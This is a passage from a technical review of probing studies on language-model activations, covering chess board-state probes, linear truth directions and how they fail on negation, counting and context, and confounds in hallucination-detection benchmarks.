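The probes also read different kinds of vector. Karvonen's models produce a new vector of 512 numbers after every character, so a probe can read the position at a particular moment. SONAR averages all the token vectors of a game into one. Suppose that one entry of each token vector were 1 while White had a queen and 0 afterwards. If Black captured the queen at token 96 of 100, the average would be 0.95 instead of 1. That difference could easily disappear among other variation, unless the encoder encoded the final position in every token's vector. Training probes on a chess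 model's vectors, averaged over each game, would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

Nellessen's random games are also harder than the human games on which Karvonen tested the board probes. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger chess model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. This drop shows that random games are unusual input even for a model trained on chess. It doesn't prove that the model lost track of the board, because, as Karvonen suggests, the model may have imitated weak players.

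### Testing whether the moves are still there

SONAR's decoder can help test whether the information is absent from the vector or just hard for a linear probe to access. If the decoder can rebuild a random game exactly, the vector must contain the moves, and a chess program can work out the board from them. The decoder may fill in missing details of an English sentence, but it is very unlikely to guess a random game. With 20 options per move, as at the start of a game, the chance of guessing 20 moves in a row is about one in 10²⁶.

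Results for ordinary text suggest that exact reconstruction will be rare. Li (2026), in *ReconSpan*, encoded and decoded passages from 500 Wikipedia articles with SONAR:

| Passage length (tokens) | Rebuilt exactly (%) | Overlap with the original (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6 | 70.3 |
| 16 | 6.6 | 72.2 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 66.8 |
| 64 | 0 | 45.4 |
| 128 | 0 | 16.7 |

These passages were fragments cut to a fixed length, so SONAR may do better on complete sentences. Even then, it often changes words. In an example from Duquenne and colleagues, "cautioned" became "warned" and "early days" became "early stages". These changes hardly affect the meaning, but changing "Nf3" to "Nc3" puts a knight on the wrong square. A game in which each side makes 20 moves contains 40 moves and 20 move numbers, so it probably takes more than 64 tokens. SONAR's vectors probably lose some of the moves in games this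 long, and if so, no probe could reliably recover the position.

The test need not require exact reconstruction. A researcher could decode each game, replay the moves up to the first illegal one, and check whether White still has a queen. If this predicted the true answer better than always guessing the majority class, the vectors would contain information that Nellessen's linear probes had missed. A failure would be less conclusive, because the decoder improved with further training, which suggests that it may not use all the information in the vector.

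It would be best to start with short games, since SONAR sometimes rebuilds short texts exactly. If linear probes failed on games that the decoder could rebuild, the next step would be to try a non-linear probe and use an untrained encoder for comparison, as in the first Othello study.

Predicting text length could serve as a check on the probing procedure. *SPARTA* (2025) found that a single entry of SONAR's vectors correlated at −0.956 with the number of tokens across 790 texts. The paper gives the vector size as 768 instead of 1,024, so the same entry may not track length in other set-ups. But a linear probe trained on Nellessen's chess vectors should still predict the length of each game. If it could not, the problem would probably be in the data or the probe's training, and the failure on queens and material would be weak evidence about SONAR.

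## True and false factual statements in language models

The SONAR study did not include statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", whose truth depends on facts outside the text. Language models are more likely than a translation model to encode this kind of correctness, because storing the answer helps them continue "The city of Paris is in". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier studies found in such models as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, a standard by which a widely repeated error would count as true.

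### Statements built to differ only in truth

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark built small datasets that each had one topic and one sentence template:

| Topic | Template |
|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]." |
| Translations | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." |
| Number sizes | "[Number] is larger than [number]", and the same with "smaller" |
| Negations | The city and translation statements with "not" |
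| Combinations | Two city statements joined by "and" or by "or" |

*The Geometry of Truth* tries to keep anything but truth from varying with the true/false label. For example, in its false statements about which country a city is in, the wrong countries are drawn in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Where two claims are joined with "and", each is true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so the whole statement is true half the time. The paper also uses about 37,600 statements from earlier research, which are more varied and sometimes ambiguous, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

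The statement vectors came from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups in PCA plots of the template-based datasets. The SONAR plots of intact and jumbled sentences had shown no such separation, but those sentences varied much more in subject matter. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the first principal component, computed from the city statements alone, also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including some of the borrowed ones.

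The plots varied with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the number statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, "larger" and "smaller" statements each separated by truth, but in opposite directions, so true "larger" statements lay on the same side as false "smaller" ones. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts, while smaller ones represent surface features.

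### Transfer to a new topic

A probe that works on held-out city statements might have learned something specific to cities, so Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on other topics. A difference-of-means probe trained on statements about number sizes classified 97% of the Spanish translations correctly in both larger models, although the two datasets share almost no vocabulary.

The probes might be detecting probability rather than truth, because true statements are often more likely as text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between truth and log-probability was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the translations. For the negated versions, it was −0.63 and −0.89, respectively. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 non-factual texts that ended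 in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on the translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the truth probes must have used more than probability.

Wording is another possible explanation. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and characters from the same statements. On the city statements they scored 46%, so the precautions against cues such as "China" worked. On number sizes they scored 97–99%, because a statement that begins with "Ninety-eight is larger" is nearly always true. A high probe score within the number datasets is therefore weak evidence about the model. The transfer results are much stronger:

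| Training statements | Test statements | Wording classifier | Probe, 13-billion model | Probe, 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger only | Smaller | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

All figures are accuracies, and guessing would score 0.50. In the first row, the probe closes 94% of the gap between the wording classifier's accuracy and perfect accuracy. Number words contain no information about Spanish vocabulary, so the probe must be using information that the model adds.

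The results in the lower half of the table are much worse. Both probes trained only on affirmative city statements did poorly on statements containing "not", and the larger model's probe did worse than the smaller model's. The 70-billion model's score of 0.55 on "smaller" statements is barely better than guessing, even though the PCA plot showed both kinds of number statement separating in the same direction.

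### Why negated statements can come out backwards

The wording classifier trained on "larger" statements got every "smaller" statement wrong. It had learned that a large first number means "true", and the word "smaller" reverses that rule. A probe can make the same mistake with "not" if it detects how closely two things are associated. Marks and Tegmark give this as a possible explanation for their plots, and four statements are enough to show how it would work:

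| Statement | Closely associated? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No |
| Paris is not in France. | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia. | No | Yes |

Association and truth always agree in the two affirmative statements, so a probe trained on them cannot learn which one to detect. If association has the larger effect on the vectors, the probe will mostly detect association. It will give "Paris is not in France" a high score and "Paris is not in Australia" a low one, which ranks the negated statements backwards. Testing the probe on new affirmative statements will not reveal this error.

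A statement is true when its terms are closely associated or it contains "not", but not both. This is an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute from association and negation alone. If a probe correctly classifies a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements about cities it was not trained on, that is evidence that the network has combined the two features.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the non-linear classifiers that Azaria and Mitchell had presented earlier that year in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They found that the classifiers did not generalize to negated versions of their training statements, and used this failure to object to truth probes in general. A classifier that fails on negated statements may have learned a feature that only correlates with truth in its training data. Levinstein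 and Herrmann also point out that truth is hard to distinguish from related properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark accept that they cannot rule out such properties using only simple, uncontroversial statements.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) answered the negation problem in *Truth Is Universal*. They proposed that truth affects a statement vector along two directions, one of which reverses when the statement is negated. In simplified form,

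x ≈ m + τg + τpq

Here m is an average vector, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is the general truth direction, and q is the direction that depends on polarity (whether the statement contains "not").

The formula shows when a probe will fail. The means of true and false statements differ by 2(g + q) if the statements are affirmative and by 2(g − q) if they are negated. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements has w = 2(g + q), so the average true negated statement outscores the average false one by

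w · 2(g − q) = 4(|g|² − |q|²)

This is negative whenever q is longer than g, and the probe then ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves w = 2g. That would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred well to negated statements about translations after training on both affirmative and negated statements about cities.

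The formula also accounts for a rotation in their plots of the 13-billion model. In early layers, affirmative and negated city statements separated in opposite directions. At layer 12 the two axes were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. If g and q are at right angles to each other, the cosine of the angle between the two axes is

(|g|² − |q|²) / (|g|² + |q|²)

This rises from −1 to 1 as g grows relative to q.

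Poulis and colleagues measured this change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. If these shares are proportional to |q|² and |g|², the two axes are about 126° apart. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 33%, which gives 90° under the same assumption. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-dependent direction's share was shrinking.

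The probe scores change across layers in the same way. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards, but it ranked negated statements backwards in layers 4–10, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers, the same training data produced a probe that worked on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure reflects a stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. The formula still describes the early layers well. However, studying only layer 7, only layer 12 or only layer 20 would have led to three different conclusions about how this model represents truth.

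### Statements that require counting

Poulis and colleagues also made the factual statements harder without requiring any new facts. A probe trained on statements about one city transferred well to pairs of these statements joined by "and". It also transferred to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can judge by checking both cities, as with an "and" statement.

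Transfer almost disappeared when the lists had five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained directly on five-city lists reached 0.82. The vectors therefore contained some usable information about whether the count was right, but not along the direction that worked for simpler statements. When probes were trained and tested on lists of the same length, most of the drop occurred between two cities and three, and longer lists made little further difference. This suggests that counting is the obstacle, although longer lists also make longer sentences. Poulis and colleagues also did not check how often the models could answer these questions themselves, and if a model cannot count the cities, its vectors have no information about the correct count for a probe to find.

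Transfer in the other direction was stronger when the probe was trained on equations with one operation. At layer 25, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the city statements, their negations and the "and" statements. The transfer is strong evidence for a shared component, because "37 + 15 = 52" has no obvious surface feature in common with "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly.

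### Retraining probes on altered text

A probe may fail on new statements because its direction no longer fits them, even if their vectors still separate true from false. Retraining the probe on the new statements can distinguish this case from one where the vectors themselves are less separable. Suppose that true and false city statements have means four standard deviations apart, with equal normal spread in all directions, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If the separating direction turns by 90° for misspelled statements, the old probe's AUROC drops to 0.5, but a probe trained on misspelled statements would still reach 0.998. If misspelling instead moves the means to within one standard deviation of each other, even the best new linear probe reaches only 0.76.

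Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran this test with more than 2,000 probes on ten language models. They altered statements in several ways:

- one to five typing errors
- punctuation marks inserted every 5 to 25 characters
- negation
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. To measure how unfamiliar a version was, they used perplexity:

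perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For one model with public training data, versions with high perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rare in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes, non-linear probes and a method that asks the model whether a statement is correct all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. All three got worse as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.46, −0.43 and −0.64, respectively. The table gives the linear probes' slopes for four of the models. The last three datasets pair exam or quiz questions with right and wrong answers.

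| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but they are not correlation coefficients, because some fall below −1. A narrow range of perplexities can also make a slope steep, so the 70-billion-parameter model did not necessarily lose the most accuracy. The Gemma slopes are also hard to interpret, because a flat slope can mean either that the representation is robust or that the probe was poor from the start. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their size comparison because its probe started at an AUROC of only 0.59.

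In Llama 3.1 8B, negation did not reduce the performance of retrained linear and non-linear probes. The vectors therefore still contain the information, and the backwards scores on negated statements come from applying a direction learned on affirmative statements. Translating statements from English into French sharply reduced AUROC, even though it did not measurably raise perplexity.

These results support a claim about the representation because each probe could fit a new direction. But they do not show that the model has lost the fact. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so another layer might have worked better for misspelled or translated text. Some alterations also remove information from the text, which may have lowered what Garg calls the ceiling as well as the score. Five wrong characters can make a city's name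 unrecognizable to a person too, and a bad translation can make a true statement false.

The differences between subjects call for similar caution. On the MMLU exam questions, the non-linear probe's slope was −0.57 for sociology and −2.04 for high-school world history, although the original AUROCs were similar (0.80 and 0.83). The history questions were about ten times as long, so punctuation at fixed intervals disrupted them in many more places. Limiting the analysis to questions the model had answered correctly did not flatten the slopes, so the model's inability to answer some questions is not the main reason for the decline.

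### Instructions and context

Small changes to the text around a statement can also rotate the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new probe directions were almost at right angles to the old ones, and in some layers the old probes did much worse on the new prompts. Several differently worded questions produced directions similar to each other. A meaningless opening sentence, "Green table running bright", also changed the direction, but less.

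Removing "Answer:" while keeping the question brought the direction back close to the original. Where the probe reads the vector therefore seems to matter as much as the question. After "Answer:", the model is about to produce a verdict, and its vector probably reflects that task. The question also raised the average AUROC for transfer from arithmetic to facts, from 0.96 to 1.0 for one-operation equations and up to 0.96 for two-operation equations. Asking for a judgement may lead the model to represent different kinds of correctness more similarly.

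*Truth-Value Judgment in Language Models* (Schouten et al., 2025) shows that a premise placed before a statement can also change a truth probe's output for that statement. This is not necessarily a defect. If a story is set in a world where Paris belongs to Egypt, "Paris is in Egypt" is true in the story but false in reality. If the probe's output depends on the premise, its direction represents something like "true given the text so far", which is more useful than real-world truth for predicting the next word.

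In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far context turns what they call truth vectors. They instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they computed a truth vector by subtracting the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, then measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage. The angle was close to 90° in early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in the two larger models. After that it stayed level or rose again. It never reached zero, and it was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when the passage agreed with it.

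Adding any text causes some of this movement. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the vectors 13° to 22° further than various kinds of random text did. Passages that agreed with it turned them no more than random text did, and sometimes less. In the two smaller models, random text often had at least as much effect as a relevant passage.

These angles are also hard to interpret as a property of truth, because they don't depend on which label is correct. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged, so the results would be identical if every label in the dataset were wrong. Adarsh and colleagues measured how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement. That contrast may well involve whether the model represents the statement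 as true, but the angle alone cannot establish this. Probes on bare statements, such as Marks and Tegmark's, do depend on the labels.

### Neither true nor false

A probe with one threshold labels every text true or false, even when neither label makes sense. A score near the threshold could mean that the model has conflicting evidence, that it lacks information about the subject, or that the text is unlike the training data. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticize this two-way labeling and propose three classes: true, false and neither. The third class can include a statement about an invented town, since the model has no relevant knowledge. They also use the vectors of all the tokens in a statement instead of only the last one.

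Impossible statements such as "A figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle" are false in a different way from "Paris is in Australia". Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and philosophical puzzles. The 85 prompts came from 17 cases, each with several wordings and one coherent counterpart, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle." Lee kept all versions of a case in the same data split.

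A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5. Text length reached 0.54, and classifiers based on words or characters reached at most 0.52. The model itself distinguished the prompts much less well, labelling 58 of the 85 "paradox". The vectors therefore contain information about coherence that the model's answers did not fully reflect. However, Lee wrote every coherent prompt as a control for an incoherent one, so some difference in how the two kinds were written could have helped the probe.

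In the same study's PCA plots, the first component at layer 12 explained 92% of the variance, but it was almost perfectly correlated with vector length. After Lee rescaled all the vectors to the same length, the first component explained only 26%. A researcher could easily have mistaken the original component for an important conceptual distinction.

Lee did not compare contradictions with statements that are false but coherent, so the experiment cannot show whether the two have different directions in the embeddings. A researcher could test this by applying a probe trained on city statements to Lee's contradictions, and Lee's probe to false but coherent statements. If falsehood and contradiction have separate directions, "Paris is in Australia" should score low for truth and high for coherence.

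### One truth direction or several?

The main evidence for a general truth direction is that probes transfer between very different kinds of statements. Probes trained on one topic worked on another that had little in common with it, as with number sizes and Spanish vocabulary, or equations and the locations of cities. Neither wording nor probability explains these results. Researchers have also changed whether models labeled statements true or false by shifting vectors along such directions, which makes it less likely that the directions are artifacts of the probes' training.

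However, the same methods produce different directions in different layers, under different instructions and for statements that require counting. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu et al., 2024) found that probes trained on a single task did not generalize across tasks, but that training on more than 40 datasets helped. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying et al., 2026) proposes that models have some truth directions that apply more generally than others, and that how well a probe transfers depends partly on whether a statement is true empirically, logically or within a fiction.

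Both sets of results make sense if each kind of statement has its own truth axis, made up of a shared part and a local part. Suppose true and false statements are six standard deviations apart along their own topic's axis, and the axes for two topics have a cosine of 1/3, which puts them about 71° apart. A probe trained on one topic then separates the other topic's true and false statements by 6 · 1/3 = 2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Two topics can therefore have truth directions at a large angle to each other and still share enough for a probe to transfer well. When the classes are closer together along their own axis, as they seem to be for counting and long equations, the same shared part may be too weak to use. With an original distance of 1.5 standard deviations, the transferred probe's AUROC would be only 0.64.

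*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that, in small language models, a full linear probe did better than a single truth axis, and that its advantage grew with the share of facts the model could not produce. One direction therefore seems to capture truth best where the model knows the answers. The axes for individual categories of fact were also arranged similarly across models. Agreement was positive in all 91 pairwise comparisons and averaged 0.80 after correction for measurement error. Such agreement would not be expected if the category axes were only noise from training probes on small datasets. The shared arrangement was absent from the input vectors, before the first layer.

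## Right and wrong answers that a model gives itself

When researchers label a model's own answers instead of statements they supply, the labels depend on the model, and the researchers lose control over the wording. Marks and Tegmark could choose false statements that differed from the true ones in little except truth. But a model's right answers may be shorter than its wrong ones, name more common people and places, or come mostly from easier questions.

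Testing a probe only on a model's own answers removes one ambiguity. Wong and colleagues trained probes to predict which option a model would select in multiple-choice prompts. If the model usually selects the right option, such a probe is hard to distinguish from one that detects correctness. When every text is an answer the model gave, a probe cannot use selection as a cue in this way.

### Cues in the answer and the question

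In this made-up set of 200 answers, half are right:

| Length of answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three words | 80 | 30 |
| Longer | 20 | 70 |

A probe that uses only length and labels every short answer as right would classify 80 + 70 = 150 answers correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Testing it on new answers from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because they would show the same link between length and correctness.

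The question can also provide a cue. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), pronoun resolution (Winobias) and maths problems.

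| Where the probe reads | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: pronouns | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: trivia | Llama 3: pronouns | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| End of the whole reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| End of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer is the part of the reply that makes it right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, can only predict whether the model will answer correctly. For Mistral on trivia, that probe has an AUROC of 0.76, while the probe on the exact answer reaches about 0.85.

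Orgad and colleagues also tested a probe on different answers to the same question, so it could not rely on the question's difficulty. They drew 30 answers per question from Mistral and kept the one with the highest probe score. This raised accuracy on all three datasets. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model had shown no preference for the right answer. The probe must therefore have used something about the answers themselves, though this could include their length or how common they were.

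Orgad and colleagues see a disconnect between what the model encodes and what it writes, but a probe also has the advantage of learning from labelled examples of the task. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), compared linear probes' judgments of supplied answers with the probabilities that two older models gave those answers. On one dataset of factual claims, the probe for GPT-J was 71% accurate and the model's own output 50%, but on a set of yes-or-no questions the difference was less than one percentage point. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On two of the three datasets, there were few cases in which the probe was confident in the right answer and the model was confident in the wrong one.

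### Benchmarks that give the label away

Researchers often call a model's false or unsupported claims hallucinations, and several benchmarks exist for detecting them. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined one of these, RAGTruth, in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. In RAGTruth, models answer questions about documents, summarize them, or turn structured data into text. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

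Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every data-to-text response a hallucination and every other response correct. It had an AUROC of 0.71, while published detectors based on the model's activations or attention scored between 0.70 and 0.75. One version of the best detector reached 0.73 on the whole benchmark but only 0.40, 0.58 and 0.64 on the three tasks separately. The overall AUROC can be higher because it also compares responses from different tasks, and a detector can rank many of those pairs correctly by recognizing the task. A linear probe could identify the data-to-text task from the model's activations without error.

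A logistic regression probe also detected some signal within each task, scoring 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.80 overall. The lower scores are better estimates of how well it detects hallucinations.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods and found that the prompts in four of its six datasets contained the reference answer. On the question-answering benchmark HaluEval, simply comparing the wording of the wrong and reference answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without a language model. A probe given only one answer cannot make this comparison, so 0.98 is a fair baseline only when the prompt contains the reference.

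They also reran one of their own probes on HaluEval, using answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written itself. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Part of this drop may have another cause, since a model's own mistakes can be subtler than wrong answers written for a benchmark. Either way, the score of 0.96 is a poor guide to how well the probe would detect the model's own errors.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.91 for the best probes on HaluBench, compared with 0.77 for the text baseline. On RAGTruth, the same kinds of probe scored about 0.47, which is no better than guessing.

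### Asking whether "True" or "False" fits

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, changed the labels to remove cues such as length. They append "True" or "False" to each answer and train the probe to predict whether the word fits:

| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "True" | Fits |
| Right | "False" | Does not fit |
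| Wrong | "True" | Does not fit |
| Wrong | "False" | Fits |

All four classes are equally common. The answer alone cannot predict the label, because exactly one of "True" and "False" fits each answer. The appended word alone cannot predict it either, because half the answers are right. In the length example, the 110 short answers become 220 examples, and the appended word fits in 110 of them. A probe that uses only length therefore scores 50% instead of 75%.

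Bhandari and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They drew 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions and labelled each one by approximate match with the reference answer. This gave between 643,000 and 1.22 million training examples per model. The probes took the activation at the appended word as input. The non-linear probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, and the strongest linear probe on TriviaQA was linear discriminant analysis.

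They then tested the probes, without retraining, on HaluEval and on PopQA, whose questions are about obscure people, places and works. For HaluEval, they gave the models only the questions, without the accompanying passages. The table shows test AUROCs.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Non-linear | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma | Linear discriminant | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
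| Llama | Non-linear | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama | Linear discriminant | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen | Non-linear | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen | Linear discriminant | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The non-linear probe beat every linear one in five of the six tests on new datasets. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where a difference-of-means probe reached 0.67 despite doing poorly on TriviaQA. The PopQA labels are less reliable because the matching procedure counted requests for clarification as wrong answers. These requests made up 16% of Qwen's responses and 22% of Llama's on PopQA, but usually no more than about 1% on TriviaQA.

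To find out whether the new labels helped, Bhandari and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on ordinary right/wrong labels, using the activation at the end of the answer:

| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Does the word fit? | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma | Right or wrong | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama | Does the word fit? | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
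| Llama | Right or wrong | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen | Does the word fit? | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen | Right or wrong | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

For Gemma and Llama, probes trained on ordinary labels did better on TriviaQA but worse on both new datasets. One would expect this if those probes had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. Overall, the new labels transferred better in five of six tests.

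However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the probes also read different tokens. The model may have processed an answer further by the time it reaches "True" or "False", which could help a probe even with ordinary labels. In three of the six transfer tests, the number of answers also differed between the two probes. For Gemma on HaluEval, there were 856 answers for the new labels and 2,572 for the ordinary ones. In the three tests with matching numbers, the new labels did better than the ordinary ones by 0.07 and 0.02 in two tests and worse by 0.01 in the third.

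Bhandari and colleagues also applied the new probes to TriviaQA answers with no word appended. The non-linear probe still had an AUROC of 0.70 for Gemma but was no better than chance for Llama and Qwen. For those two models, the probe seems to depend on how the model processes the appended word.

### Is a linear probe enough?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that simple probes suffice. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets of supplied right and wrong answers. These are the average AUROCs:

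| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |

The neural network's score never differed from logistic regression's by more than 0.002, which is good evidence that a non-linear probe had no advantage on these datasets. Answer length alone scored at most 0.61.

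Lee and colleagues also removed the difference between the class means from the vectors, and detection fell to 0.499. This is weaker evidence, because logistic regression scores about 50% whenever the two classes have the same mean, as with the balanced sums, even if a non-linear signal remains.

Lee and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 to the difficulty of estimating covariance, though the gap might suggest that the classes differ in more than their means. Linear discriminant analysis uses Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. For vectors with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million separate values. Their TruthfulQA dataset has 4,135 examples, which leaves about 3,300 in each training set. That is fewer than the number of dimensions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

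Shrinkage solves this by mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix. If all entries have been rescaled to a variance of 1, it uses

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ̂ + αI

where Σ̂ is the estimate, I is the identity matrix, which treats the entries as uncorrelated, and α lies between 0 and 1. With shrinkage, discriminant analysis closes (0.920 − 0.834) / (0.952 − 0.834) = 73% of the gap. On this view, a complex probe can appear to find non-linear structure when the linear probe beside it merely has a bad covariance estimate.

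Bhandari and colleagues tested this explanation with much more data. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the variances estimated from n examples in d dimensions range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For their Llama model, d is 3,072, so with 20,000 examples the estimates range from 0.37 to 1.94, and Σ⁻¹ gives some directions five times as much weight as others only because of sampling error. With all 1.22 million examples, the range narrows to 0.90 to 1.10.

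Using all the data raised the linear discriminant's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.557 to 0.610 for Llama and from 0.599 to 0.632 for Qwen. Shrinkage then added at most 0.01. The non-linear probes still scored much higher, at 0.687 and 0.732, so poor covariance estimates cannot explain the remaining gap.

Both groups can be right, because their probes predict different things. Suppose one coordinate of the vector records whether the answer is right and another records whether the appended word is "True". Correctness is then encoded linearly. But whether the word fits depends on both coordinates together, as legality did in the chess openings, and a neural network can compute this combination while a linear probe cannot. So non-linear probes can do better on this task even if correctness is encoded linearly.

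The same ability could bring back the cues that the new labels were supposed to remove. In the length example, a non-linear probe could learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. Each of the 200 answers now appears twice, and this rule is right both times whenever the original length rule was right, so it classifies 300 of 400 examples correctly, again 75%. Balancing the classes prevents a probe from succeeding with length alone, but not with length combined with the appended word.

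Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may compute the agreement in this way and remain susceptible to such cues. The better transfer is some evidence against this, since a rule based on length should transfer no better with the new labels than with the old ones. A more direct check would be to train the same network on only the appended word and surface features of the answer, which would show how well it can do from the text alone. Another would be to compare linear and non-linear probes on only the examples that end in "True", where "fits" means "right" and every probe reads the same token.

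### Do the probes work on other datasets?

The two groups also used different kinds of answers, which can greatly affect the results. In a pilot with Qwen 2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, a probe on supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943. When Lee and colleagues applied the difference of means from supplied answers to the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477. The directions for supplied and own answers were almost at right angles (cosine −0.095). High scores on supplied answers therefore don't show that a probe will work on answers the model wrote.

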